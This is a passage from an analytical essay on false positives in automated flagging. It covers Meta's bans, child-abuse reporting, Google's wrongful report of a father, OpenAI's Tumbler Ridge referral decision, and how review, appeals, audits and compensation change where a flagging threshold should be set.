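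The Oversight Board, which Meta set up and funds to review its decisions, criticised Meta in April 2025 for announcing the changes hastily and without showing that it had assessed their effect on human rights. In September 2026 it criticised Meta again for failing to protect people from harmful deepfakes, which are realistic fake images or recordings. MediaPost's *Meta Must Do More To Protect Users From Deepfakes, Oversight Board Says* (2026) reports that the Board was especially concerned in its two decisions about the harassment of women and refugees. A deepfake that humiliates one woman can ruin her reputation however few people see it, so a rise in prevalence of only a few hundredths of a percentage point would not justify ignoring it.

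A partial aggregationist could defend much of Meta's approach. Losing an ordinary post and seeing an ordinary insult are harms of similar size, so Meta can add them up and choose the removal threshold with the lowest total. Neither harm counts against the much larger harm to someone driven out of public life by threats. Posts that threaten or humiliate an identifiable person therefore need a lower removal threshold than other posts.

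### Strikes before a closed account

Platforms often close an account only after several violations. Under rules Meta introduced in 2023, most violations lead to a strike that lasts a year. The first strike brings a warning, and the next few may block features such as posting in groups. A user with seven strikes can't post for a day, and one with ten can't post for 30 days. Meta may close the account if the violations continue.

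Strikes protect innocent people well if mistakes are independent. If someone makes 1,000 innocent posts a year, and each has a one-in-1,000 chance of being wrongly removed and earning a strike, they would expect one undeserved strike a year. Their chance of getting ten in a year would be only about one in nine million.

Software tends to repeat the same mistake on the same kind of post. If a breast cancer charity posts pictures of surgical scars, the software may wrongly flag them every week. If each of the charity's 1,000 posts a year has a 1% chance of leading to a wrongful strike, the charity has a 54% chance of getting at least ten that year. Repeated flags are therefore much weaker evidence than they look when they all come from one piece of software and concern one kind of content. A platform should check whether the flags share a cause before it closes the account.

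Even a deserved strike may be poor evidence that a person meant to break the rules. Meta lets users remove their first strike for a non-severe violation by completing a short course on its rules. Nearly half of the users who answered Meta's questions said they hadn't known the rule they broke. Users removed more than two million strikes this way in three months of 2025. The course avoids punishing people for ignorance at little risk, since a deliberate offender gains only one extra chance.

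For the most severe violations, including child sexual exploitation, Meta can close an account after a single flag. This is reasonable when the flag is right, because waiting for ten violations would leave children unprotected. However, innocent users lose the protection that strikes give, so a single mistaken flag can close their accounts.

### The bans of 2025

In the summer of 2025, many people said that Meta had closed their accounts and falsely accused them of child sexual exploitation. More than 100 contacted the BBC. Some had lost a decade of messages and photographs, others had lost customers, and several said the accusation had made them ill with worry. They also feared that Meta had reported them to the police.

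Meta restored some of the accounts after the BBC asked about them. It admitted that a technical error had wrongly suspended some Facebook groups, but denied there was a wider problem with individual accounts. Meta therefore made some mistakes, but nobody outside the company knows how many. The number of complaints is a poor guide, because some guilty people will claim to be innocent, and some of those wrongly suspended will give up without contacting a journalist.

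*Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July that Meta's software was still closing accounts by mistake, and that people who appealed often dealt only with more software. *Meta-Beschäftigte werfen der KI-Moderation falsche Löschungen vor* (Dobler, 2026) reports similar criticism from Meta employees. The employees' criticism is stronger evidence than complaints from banned users, because employees have no account to win back, but neither shows how common the mistakes are.

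Meta's precision figures measure decisions about content, not accounts, so they don't show how often Meta closes accounts by mistake. Meta (2026) says it removed over 1.8 million accounts in three months on suspicion of sextortion, in which criminals threaten to publish someone's intimate pictures unless the victim pays. If 1% of those closures were mistakes, Meta would have closed the accounts of 18,000 innocent people. The true rate could be much lower, because criminals open many accounts that no ordinary user relies on. Meta could estimate the rate by re-examining a random sample of closed accounts, as it already does with posts.

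In January 2026, the Oversight Board took its first case about permanently closing an account. The account belonged to an Instagram user with a large following who had posted threats against a journalist and slurs against politicians. The user didn't have enough strikes for automatic closure, but Meta's staff decided the posts were bad enough to close the account anyway. The case raises the question of when a few severe violations justify skipping the usual steps. It is less useful for judging mass automated bans, because people had reviewed the account and there was little doubt about who had posted what.

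### How child abuse reports reach the police

Federal law requires an American platform that learns of child abuse images on its service to report them to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a non-profit clearing house. NCMEC tries to work out where the suspect lives and passes the report to the police there, often in another country. Van Dort notes in *Closing the Reporting Gap* that platforms don't have to search for such material, but the largest can be fined up to $850,000 for failing to report what they know about. No similar fine exists for reporting an innocent person, so a cautious company has good reason to report doubtful cases.

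Facebook, Instagram and Threads sent more than 8.3 million reports in 2025. The quarterly number rose from 1.7 million in the first quarter to 2.6 million in the last, while Meta was reducing its removals of milder content. Reports of inappropriate contact with children, such as an adult asking a child for sexual pictures, more than doubled, from 281,000 to 660,000. The totals don't show whether Meta found more of the abuse, whether there was more of it, or whether the company reported weaker cases.

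The number of reports can exceed the number of suspects. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, says it may send several reports about one user or one image. Reports to NCMEC from all sources fell from about 36 million in 2023 to 20.5 million in 2024, partly because of a new way of bundling related reports.

Police forces find very different shares of these reports useful. German federal police received about 206,000 reports through NCMEC in 2024 and found that 48% did not describe a crime under German law. Irish police received 4,192 reports in 2020, confirmed abuse material in 852 (20%), could act on 409 (10%) and classed 471 (11%) as false positives. Researchers at Stanford University found in 2024 that between 5% and 8% of reports in the United States led to an arrest.

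Some of the other 92–95% of American reports were about guilty people, since the police may be unable to trace a suspect or may have no officer free to investigate. A German report can also be correct about an image that is legal in Germany. The Irish figure of 11% is therefore a better starting point for estimating how often reports are wrong, although it comes from one small country and is several years old. Those mistakes could have lasting effects, because Irish police kept files on people they had already cleared, according to the Irish Council for Civil Liberties.

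False positives also harm children. If a police unit can examine 100 reports a month and half of them are useful, it can follow up 50 real cases. If platforms lower their thresholds until only a quarter are useful, the unit can follow up only 25, unless it can pick out the urgent ones at a glance. A lower threshold could then leave more children with abusers, even though platforms reported more of them. More police time would reduce this problem, as would a score on each report showing how certain the platform was.

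### Known images and new ones

Platforms find most known abuse images by matching. Software turns each picture into a short code, called a hash, and compares it with the codes of pictures that investigators have already identified. For new pictures, a platform needs a model that estimates how likely each one is to show abuse, and more of the mistakes come from these estimates.

In 2021 Apple proposed an unusually cautious threshold for known images. Its software would have compared them with the pictures people uploaded to its online storage, and staff would have reviewed an account only after about 30 matches. Apple assumed that an innocent picture had at most a one-in-a-million chance of matching. At that rate, someone with 10,000 pictures would have about a 1% chance of one false match. Across a billion such accounts, a threshold of one match would flag about 10 million innocent people,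 a threshold of two would flag about 50,000, and a threshold of four would probably flag nobody.

Apple set the threshold at 30 matches to leave a wide margin for error, aiming for less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of wrongly flagging a given account in a year. But someone with 20 known abuse images would have escaped. Anyone who thinks missing an abuser is far worse than having Apple's staff look at an account by mistake should prefer a lower threshold, perhaps five or six, as long as false matches are independent of each other. Apple dropped the plan in 2022, mainly because critics feared that governments would make it search for other material.

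### The father and the medical photographs

Google's software for finding new images led to the best-known wrongful report. In February 2021 a father in San Francisco, whom The New York Times called Mark, noticed his toddler's genitals were swollen. A nurse asked for photographs before a video appointment. Mark took them on his phone, the doctor prescribed antibiotics, and the boy recovered. But the phone had automatically copied the pictures to Google's online storage, where the software flagged one. An employee reviewed it, and Google reported Mark to NCMEC.

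Google closed Mark's account two days after he took the pictures. He lost his email, his contacts, photographs of his son's early life and his phone number, which Google also supplied. San Francisco police obtained warrants for his searches, location history, messages and files, and then concluded that he had committed no crime. The investigator could not reach him because his email and phone no longer worked. Google refused to restore the account even after the police had cleared him. The newspaper that published the story in August 2022 found that much the same thing had happened to a father in Houston.

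Raising the threshold would probably not have protected either father, because the software was designed to detect naked pictures of children and had detected one. Its score may have been high and perfectly calibrated as an estimate of what the picture showed. But the police needed to know whether the person who took it was abusing a child, and a picture alone can be very weak evidence of that.

A platform could reduce this kind of mistake by checking whether other evidence supports the suspicion. Several medical-looking pictures from one day, sent to a doctor, should be treated as much weaker evidence than a collection gathered over months or any attempt to share pictures with strangers. The platform could also let people download their family photographs and keep their phone number during an investigation. Losing his account did Mark more lasting damage than the police inquiry, and Google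 could have restored the account.

Two known cases are too few to show how often this happens. There may be more, since Google made over 600,000 reports in 2021 and most people would be reluctant to tell a newspaper that police had investigated them for child abuse. But some of those reports led police to real abusers, and photographs requested by family doctors are a very small part of what Google's software examines. The case gives Google a strong reason to deal better with innocent explanations, but little reason to stop making reports.

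### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025 OpenAI's software flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, who lived in the Canadian town of Tumbler Ridge, for violent content. About a dozen employees reviewed the posts, according to Van Dort. OpenAI banned the account but did not contact the police.

In February 2026 Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home, then five students and a teacher at the local school, and then herself. Bond (2026) reports in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* that about two dozen other people were injured. After the police released her name, OpenAI discovered that she had kept using ChatGPT through a second account despite the ban.

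O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained the company's decision in a letter to the Canadian government, writing that reviewers had not found "credible and imminent planning", its threshold for telling the police. Requiring a threat to be imminent means that many people who are only angry or fantasising aren't reported, but it can also mean that someone who is serious about an attack months away isn't reported either. The killings took place eight months after the ban, so the reviewers could have applied the rule correctly and still not reported the killer.

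The company has since loosened the rule, and seems to have started doing so before the killings. In a letter of 26 February, O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had made its criteria more flexible "several months ago", because a user may never mention the target, method or timing of an attack. Under the newer criteria, it would have reported the account. O'Leary doesn't mention any search of accounts that OpenAI had already banned. An organisation that lowers a threshold should apply the new one to cases that fell just short of the old one, at least where the danger may not have passed.

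The families of victims allege in their lawsuits that OpenAI's investigators did judge the threat credible and urged the company to alert the police, but that executives responsible for its public image overruled them. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, says this is false and that public relations played no part. If the families are right, changing the criteria will not be enough, because executives could still overrule investigators who apply the new ones.

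The Tumbler Ridge shooter's conversations with ChatGPT may soon be public. OpenAI tried to keep them secret but lost (Global News, *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT logs secret*). *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (The Canadian Press, 5 December 2026) reports that a Californian judge ordered their release in lawsuits by victims, their families and the government of British Columbia. The province had sued in September over the failure to notify the authorities (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*). Readers will know that a shooting followed, so they will probably find the danger more obvious than the reviewers did. A fairer test would mix the conversations with those of other banned users and ask experienced reviewers which ones they would report.

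### The case for reporting more people

Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late* quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as "deeply sorry" that the company did not alert the police. Eight deaths are a strong argument for a lower threshold for reporting, and the cost formula also supports one, because even a small probability of a massacre may justify a report.

The police may also know things a platform doesn't. Canadian officers had visited Van Rootselaar's home several times over mental health concerns and had once removed guns. A worrying conversation with a chatbot might have seemed much more serious to them than it did to OpenAI. If the conversation alone suggested a one-in-1,000 chance of an attack, and this history was 20 times as common among future attackers as among other people who write such things, the chance would rise to about 2%.

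US law lets a company disclose messages in an emergency that involves a danger of death or serious injury, but does not require it to. Van Dort wants lawmakers to make platforms report serious threats to a central body, modelled on the one for child abuse. Experts there would decide which cases to pass to the police. This would take the decision away from companies that may worry about their reputation, and the experts could compare reports from several platforms. But as the child abuse system shows, if companies were fined for reporting too little but not for reporting too much, the experts could receive far more cases than they had time to read.

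### What a lower bar would do to innocent people

Most people who write about violence will never hurt anyone. They include novelists, people venting about an ex-partner and people with frightening thoughts they would never act on. OpenAI has pointed to the risk that police will turn up at the homes of people who have broken no law. Van Dort agrees that a startled person may react in a way that leads to serious harm.

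The balance depends on numbers that nobody has published. Suppose that lowering the threshold for reporting users to the police adds 10,000 reports a year, that ten of the people reported would otherwise each carry out an attack that kills eight people, and that reporting an attacker has a one-in-five chance of stopping the attack. The lower threshold would prevent two attacks and save 16 lives on average. It would also send officers to 9,990 people who were never going to attack anyone. If one in 1,000 of those visits led to a death, about ten people would die, and the lower threshold would still save lives overall. If one in 500 did, about 20 people would die, which is more than the 16 saved.

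This example has deaths on both sides, so a partial aggregationist can add them up. On this view, an hour of embarrassment for each of the others should not outweigh a massacre, but weeks in jail or the loss of a job might be serious enough to count.

Another, less visible harm is that some people with violent thoughts will stop mentioning them to a chatbot if they believe it will report them. A few of them might otherwise have taken its advice to call a helpline. Others would switch to a service that reports nobody, where no reviewer would see a real threat. This effect could be small, and its size can't be determined from OpenAI's figures, but it would reduce the benefit of every further cut in the threshold.

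A conversation with an officer trained in mental health is much less dangerous than an armed raid, so platforms could justify a lower bar for reporting to a police force that offered such conversations. Platforms can also do more before they involve the police. Constantin (2026), in *ChatGPT teen safety*, reports that ChatGPT will be able to end conversations in which someone fixates on violence, and that OpenAI may pause the account if this keeps happening. Since July 2026, OpenAI has alerted parents with linked accounts when it closes their child's account over violence. A mistaken alert could cause trouble at home, but parents are likely to know whether their child was writing a story.

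### More than 200 referrals

*Our commitment to community safety* (2026) sets out OpenAI's current policy, which is still to report people to the police only when there is an "imminent and credible risk" to others. Software flags a conversation and a trained employee reads it in context. The most worrying cases are investigated further, and mental health experts advise on difficult ones. The wording is close to that of 2025, so any real change is in how reviewers interpret it.

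OpenAI made more than 200 such referrals between July and September 2026. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that the company gave no earlier figure for comparison and did not say how many referrals led to arrests, so readers cannot tell whether OpenAI has lowered its bar for referrals since Tumbler Ridge. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports of child abuse material for the first half of 2026, about 300 times as many per quarter. Violent messages are harder to judge than known abuse images, which are usually illegal wherever they appear, because a violent message may be a crime, fiction or an expression of passing anger.

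OpenAI says the referrals help to disrupt violent plots, and it has linked to news reports of two cases. In one, a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil had allegedly spent two months discussing plans with ChatGPT to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI alerted the FBI, which told the Brazilian government. The man spent 54 days in custody before he was released with an electronic tag and banned from approaching his son. If the accusation is true, the referral may have saved a child's life. His lawyer says he is not guilty and that OpenAI handed over his messages without ChatGPT's replies.

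The chatbot's replies could matter a lot, because a message that looks like a plan may be an answer to a question from the chatbot, or part of a story the person was writing with it. A company that reports somebody should send enough of the conversation for the police to recognise an innocent explanation, even though this reveals more of the person's private life.

OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027, but has not committed to including error rates. Two especially useful figures would be how many of the people it reported to the police turned out to be harmless, and how many of those it investigated but didn't report went on to hurt someone. The company would need help from the police to collect either figure.

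## Reviewing flagged cases, hearing appeals and repairing mistakes

Caseworkers, content reviewers and police officers can catch a wrong flag before it hurts anyone. If they miss it, an appeal may end the harm early, and compensation may make up for part of it. Each of these steps affects how much harm a false positive does, and therefore which threshold an organisation can defend.

### A second check at the benefits agency

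The invented agency flags 4,000 innocent people and 8,000 frauds at its loose threshold. Suppose an employee reviews every flag before any payment stops, clears 60% of the innocent people and wrongly clears 10% of the frauds. The agency then suspends payments to 1,600 innocent people and stops 7,200 frauds.

The review also changes the numbers in the cost formula. A wrong flag now leads to a suspension only 40% of the time, so if a suspension does £6,000 of harm, the flag does £2,400 on average. A correct flag prevents £1,800 of loss instead of £2,000. The threshold falls from 75% to 2,400/(2,400 + 1,800), or 57%, before counting the cost of the reviewers.

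The required share of fraudulent claims is still too high to justify the loose threshold, because only 46% of the claims it adds are fraudulent. But if a wrongful suspension did £3,000 of harm, the review would lower the required share from 60% to 40%, and the loose threshold would be better.

All of this assumes that the reviewer examines each case. The next table shows what happens at the loose threshold if the reviewer examines only some of the flags and approves the rest without looking.

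| Flags examined | Innocent people suspended | Frauds stopped | Flags approved | Best threshold if a suspension does £6,000 of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4,000 | 8,000 | 100% | 75% |
| One in ten | 3,760 | 7,920 | 97% | 74% |
| Half | 2,800 | 7,600 | 87% | 69% |
| All | 1,600 | 7,200 | 73% | 57% |

If an agency lowers its threshold because it expects careful review, but reviewers approve almost every flag, it will flag more people wrongly and correct few of those mistakes. It can check for this by comparing the approval rate with the share of flags that are correct (their precision). Only 67% of these flags are correct, so a reviewer who approves 97% of them is missing nearly all the mistakes.

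### Whether people catch the machine's mistakes

The most direct evidence comes from face matching. In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) asked 801 untrained people to each judge 12 pairs of faces that commercial software had scored as similar. Nine of the 12 pairs showed two different people. At a fairly loose setting, the software wrongly matches between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000 pairs of strangers, and people accepted 8.5% of those false matches. At the strictest setting, it wrongly matches between one in 100,000 and one in a million, and people accepted 21%. They also rejected a third of the true matches.

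The mistakes that survive a strict threshold are the closest lookalikes, so it makes sense that reviewers find them harder to catch. But the strict threshold still protects far more innocent people than a loose one, so the reviewers' higher error rate is a poor reason to loosen it. In a million comparisons between strangers, a threshold that allows one false match in 1,000 produces 1,000 false matches, and at the study's rates reviewers would let through roughly 90. A threshold of one in 100,000 produces ten, and reviewers would let through two or three.

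Those reviewers never saw the software's verdict. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) asked 129 people to judge pairs of faces, then showed them a simulated system's answer and let them change their minds. Participants were told, truthfully, that the system was right 92.3% of the time. Their accuracy rose from 65.3% to 78.9%, but they would have done much better by copying the system every time. When the system was wrong, its answer made them less accurate. People who had only been guessing switched to the wrong answer in 33% of those trials, compared with 7% for people who had felt certain.

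Someone who is right 65% of the time can reasonably defer to a system that is right 92% of the time, but an organisation shouldn't count a reviewer who defers for this reason as an extra safeguard. The experiment may exaggerate the problem, since participants saw the faces for ten seconds at most and could not look again before giving their final answer.

Warnings about a system's accuracy and extra numbers alongside its advice seem to help people little. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) reports three face-matching experiments with between 75 and 94 people each. In the first, wrong advice from the system left people less accurate than they were with no advice, and describing the system as 70% rather than 95% accurate made no clear difference. In the third, showing a similarity score helped people slightly when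 the system was right but not when it was wrong.

Other information in a file can mislead reviewers too. Stewart and Kukucka (2025), in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, showed 149 people a picture of a robber and three candidates, all presumably innocent. They described one candidate, chosen at random, as having committed similar crimes, another as having been in prison at the time and the third as a former member of the Coast Guard. More than half of the participants picked someone, and 51% of those picked the man said to have committed similar crimes, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Randomly assigned confidence scores changed how similar the faces looked to participants but not whom they picked. The participants were members of the public, although police staff who run these searches often have no formal training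 either.

Professionals can also follow discriminatory advice. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 people who worked in banking or human resources in Italy and Germany for *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. Some received advice from a system that used applicants' gender and nationality, and others from one that ignored both. Participants followed the two systems equally often, even though the researchers had warned the first group that relying on theirs might lead them to discriminate.

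### Where review has worked

The best evidence in favour of human judgement comes from child protection. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) describes a randomised trial covering 4,681 cases, in which social workers in an American county decided which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. For some families, they could consult a score from 1 to 20 that predicted the child's risk of going into foster care. Hospital admissions for injuries were 21% lower among children in those families, although the workers investigated no more families overall. The workers did not simply follow the score, and Grimon and Mills estimate that they did better with it than the algorithm would have done alone.

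Unlike someone checking a face match, these workers discussed each case in teams of about five and had information the algorithm lacked, because they had just heard what the caller said. A person comparing two photographs usually has no such extra evidence, which may explain much of the difference between the results. A benefits reviewer could get extra evidence by phoning an employer or landlord.

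However, workers may not use scores as a designer expects. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (2026), Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues studied transcripts of similar discussions. Workers paid attention to very high and very low scores but disregarded those in the middle. When they disagreed with a score, they often said the algorithm put too much weight on the past.

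The time reviewers spend on each case also matters. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) examined debt cases in Los Angeles that creditors win because the defendant does not respond. Court staff spend about four minutes on each. In a random sample of 92 requests for these judgments, the court had rejected none, although six had defects serious enough to rule out a judgment.

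The researchers then gave 66 law students a checklist and up to ten minutes per case. Even without AI, the students rejected 73% of the seriously defective cases, though they also rejected 18% of the valid ones. Students with an AI assistant that quoted the relevant passages rejected 82% of the seriously defective cases and 9% of the valid ones. They also worked about a quarter faster and caught most of the assistant's mistakes. There were few seriously defective cases, so the 73% and 82% are rough estimates, but the students' results still differed greatly from the court's.

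The quotations probably helped because a reader can check them. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) reports a similar result: showing fact-checkers the evidence an AI had found, without its verdict, raised their accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the AI was right and did not detectably lower it when the AI was wrong. In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026), Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues describe an experiment with 450 people reporting illegal posts. When the AI made mistakes, people made more accurate choices if they saw arguments for and against several legal categories than if they saw a single suggestion.

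Another option is to record the person's judgement before they see the machine's, then average the two. Phillips, Jeckeln and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the power of partnership*, tested this on face matching with 73 people, from students to forensic examiners. Averaging did better than the machine alone when the person was about as accurate as the machine or moderately worse. When the person was much worse, the machine did better alone. An organisation therefore has to test its reviewers to find out whose judgements improve the result.

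Working conditions can make a well-designed review process fail. A participant in *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) worries that caseworkers using a benefits tool called Avola may be short of time and have to justify in writing any decision that departs from its advice. If caseworkers have to write a report only when they disagree with the tool, busy ones have a reason to agree. The agency could instead ask for written reasons in a random sample of all cases.

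Some organisations have too few reviewers. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) simulates a system in which software finds likely hate speech and people check it. About 1,000 moderators could prevent most exposure to hateful posts in German, but Arabic would need at least ten times as many. A platform that used the same threshold and the same number of moderators for both languages would give Arabic speakers a much weaker check.

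### Why overturn rates are not error rates

People whom a reviewer fails to clear can often appeal, but few do. Defendants respond to only 6% of debt cases in Los Angeles, according to Worledge and colleagues. If the two reversal rates for disability benefits in *Mathews v. Eldridge* cover the same cases, they imply that only about 6% of claimants appealed.

European law requires online platforms to publish figures on complaints and reversals, and users can also take a dispute to an independent body outside the courts. Meta says its European reports now cover restrictions on accounts as well as posts, and give the reasons for them. The share of appeals that succeed can be very different from the share of decisions that were wrong.

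After careful review, the invented agency suspends 1,600 innocent people and 7,200 fraudsters, so 18% of its suspensions are wrong. Suppose a quarter of the innocent people appeal and 80% of them win, while 2% of the fraudsters appeal and 10% of them win. The tribunal hears 544 appeals and overturns 334, or 61%. A critic could quote the 61%, and the agency could reply that tribunals have overturned only 3.8% of its suspensions, but neither figure is close to the true error rate of 18%.

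An overturn rate can rise because the appeals system gets worse. If the agency made the appeal form so long that only 100 people appealed, all of them innocent, and 90 won, the overturn rate would be 90%. But the appeals would help 90 innocent people instead of 320.

The people a mistake hurts most may be the least able to appeal. Someone who has been evicted may not receive letters, and someone who is ill may not manage the form. The San Francisco father whom Google reported to the police lost the email account and phone number he would have used to defend himself. So successful appeals will tend to come from people who were coping fairly well, and an agency that estimates the harm from those cases will set C_FP too low. The agency could correct this by re-examining a random sample of suspensions that nobody appealed.

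The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* reports on a study of benefit recipients' views of AI, in which a hypothetical right of appeal increased their trust only slightly.

### Protecting people while the case is open

An appeal after the payments stop comes too late to prevent missed rent. The agency could hold the hearing first and keep paying in the meantime. Suppose four-fifths of the remaining 1,600 innocent people then clear themselves and no fraudsters do, but each fraudster collects another £200 while waiting. The agency would wrongly suspend 320 people instead of 1,600. The extra payments to fraudsters would cost £1.44 million, or £1,125 for each innocent person protected.

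The threshold then falls to about 23%, because a wrong flag seldom leads to a suspension. The loose threshold is better than the strict one even if a wrongful suspension does £6,000 of harm. This comparison leaves out the cost of the hearings and the strain on innocent people who have to attend them, but both would have to be large to reverse the result. Someone who refuses to add up each taxpayer's small loss would still object to the 320 suspensions.

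Many of the 320 may be people who never answered the letter. If the agency treated silence as an admission, most of the remaining harm would fall on those least able to respond. The agency could phone or visit each person, or ask the landlord whether the person still lives there, before it stops the payments.

Continued payments are also a risk for claimants, because someone who made an honest mistake and loses the appeal may owe several months of benefits if the agency recovers the money. Repayment in small instalments would reduce this harm, as would limiting interim payments to rent and basic living costs.

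An organisation can't always give notice before it acts. A bank that lets a suspicious transfer go through while it investigates may never get the money back, and a warning could give a child abuser time to destroy evidence. In such cases the organisation can start with a step it can undo. A bank can hold one payment without closing the account, and a platform can hide a post without deleting it.

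Whether a step is reversible depends on how long it lasts. A person with three weeks' savings can survive a two-week suspension but may lose a home after two months, even if the agency eventually repays the full amount. The agency should therefore face a deadline, as the claimant does, and payments should restart automatically if the agency misses it. The deadline has to fall before the serious harm begins. An agency with a long backlog would have to flag fewer people or hire more staff, which would help discourage it from setting the threshold for flagging too low.

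### Checking cases that nobody flagged

Reviews and appeals reveal only false positives. To estimate false negatives, the agency has to investigate some of the claims its software let through. At the loose threshold, the software lets through 988,000 claims, including 2,000 frauds, or about one in 500. A random sample of 1,000 would contain about two frauds, far too few for a useful estimate. A sample of 10,000 would contain about 20, but could easily contain 12 or 29 by chance, so the agency might estimate anything from about 1,200 to 2,900 missed frauds.

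The agency would learn more for the same money by sampling more heavily just below the threshold, where fraud is more common, and adjusting for the uneven sampling in its calculation. It should still sample some of the lowest-scoring cases, in case the model misses a type of fraud. Almost all the people sampled are honest, so the check has to be mild and payments must continue.

Audits should test the reviewers too. Stewart and Kukucka suggest adding faces of people known to be innocent, such as someone who died before the crime, to the candidates a face search returns. A reviewer who picks one has made a mistake. They also recommend hiding the software's scores and having a second person check the match without knowing what the first reviewer decided. A benefits agency could similarly mix claims it has already verified into its queue of flagged cases.

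An organisation cannot review cases, hear appeals or repair mistakes properly if it throws away the records. Oswald and colleagues point out that British police routinely delete the watchlist after live face scanning, which prevents anyone independent from checking whom the cameras missed. Deleting the list protects the privacy of the many people whose photographs it contains. A regulator could instead keep a sealed copy for a few months, or attend some operations and check them on the spot.

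### What compensation can repair

Compensation seems to answer the objection that a few people suffer for the benefit of everyone else. If the agency paid £6,000 to each of the 1,600 innocent people it suspends after review, the total would be £9.6 million, or 32p per taxpayer, so the concentrated harm would become diffuse. If the money fully made up for the suspension, an anti-aggregationist would have no large individual loss to weigh against the taxpayers' small ones.

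A utilitarian has less reason to change the threshold, because compensation only moves the £6,000 cost from the claimant to taxpayers. Spreading the cost does some good, but an agency that leaves compensation out of C_FP because "the victims get their money back" ignores what taxpayers still pay.

Compensation can also give the agency a reason to be careful, provided that nearly everyone wrongly suspended receives it. If only the 320 people who win their appeals receive £6,000, the agency pays an average of £1,200 per wrongful suspension. An agency that considered only its own budget would then set the threshold at 38%, whereas paying all of them £6,000 would raise it to 75% without any review. Paying automatically whenever a claim turns out to be correct would narrow this gap. Publishing the amounts would also help. The Metropolitan Police paid Shaun Thompson a settlement after wrongly stopping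 him, but Oswald and colleagues note that the sum is undisclosed, so the public cannot tell how much the force thinks such a mistake is worth.

The harder question is whether compensating people afterwards makes it acceptable to harm them without their consent. Governments already do something similar when they take land for a road and pay the owner its value. Many people accept this if the road is important and the price is fair. The same argument could apply to a delayed payment if the agency makes up what the person lost and adds something for the worry.

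The case for relying on later compensation is much weaker for losses that money can't replace. A family that receives £6,000 one year after an eviction does not get back the tenancy or the children's places at their old school. If a parent lost custody because they had nowhere to live, a later payment would not return the months apart, and a court might decide that the child should not move again. Someone whose health collapsed under the strain may never recover. The agency still owes these people compensation, but it can't use the promise of compensation to justify the risk.

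The agency can also make repairs that cost little, such as correcting its own records, notifying every organisation it shared the accusation with, and writing to a landlord or employer to explain that the claimant did nothing wrong. If it leaves the old flag in the file, the model may treat the mistake as a sign of fraud and flag the same person again.
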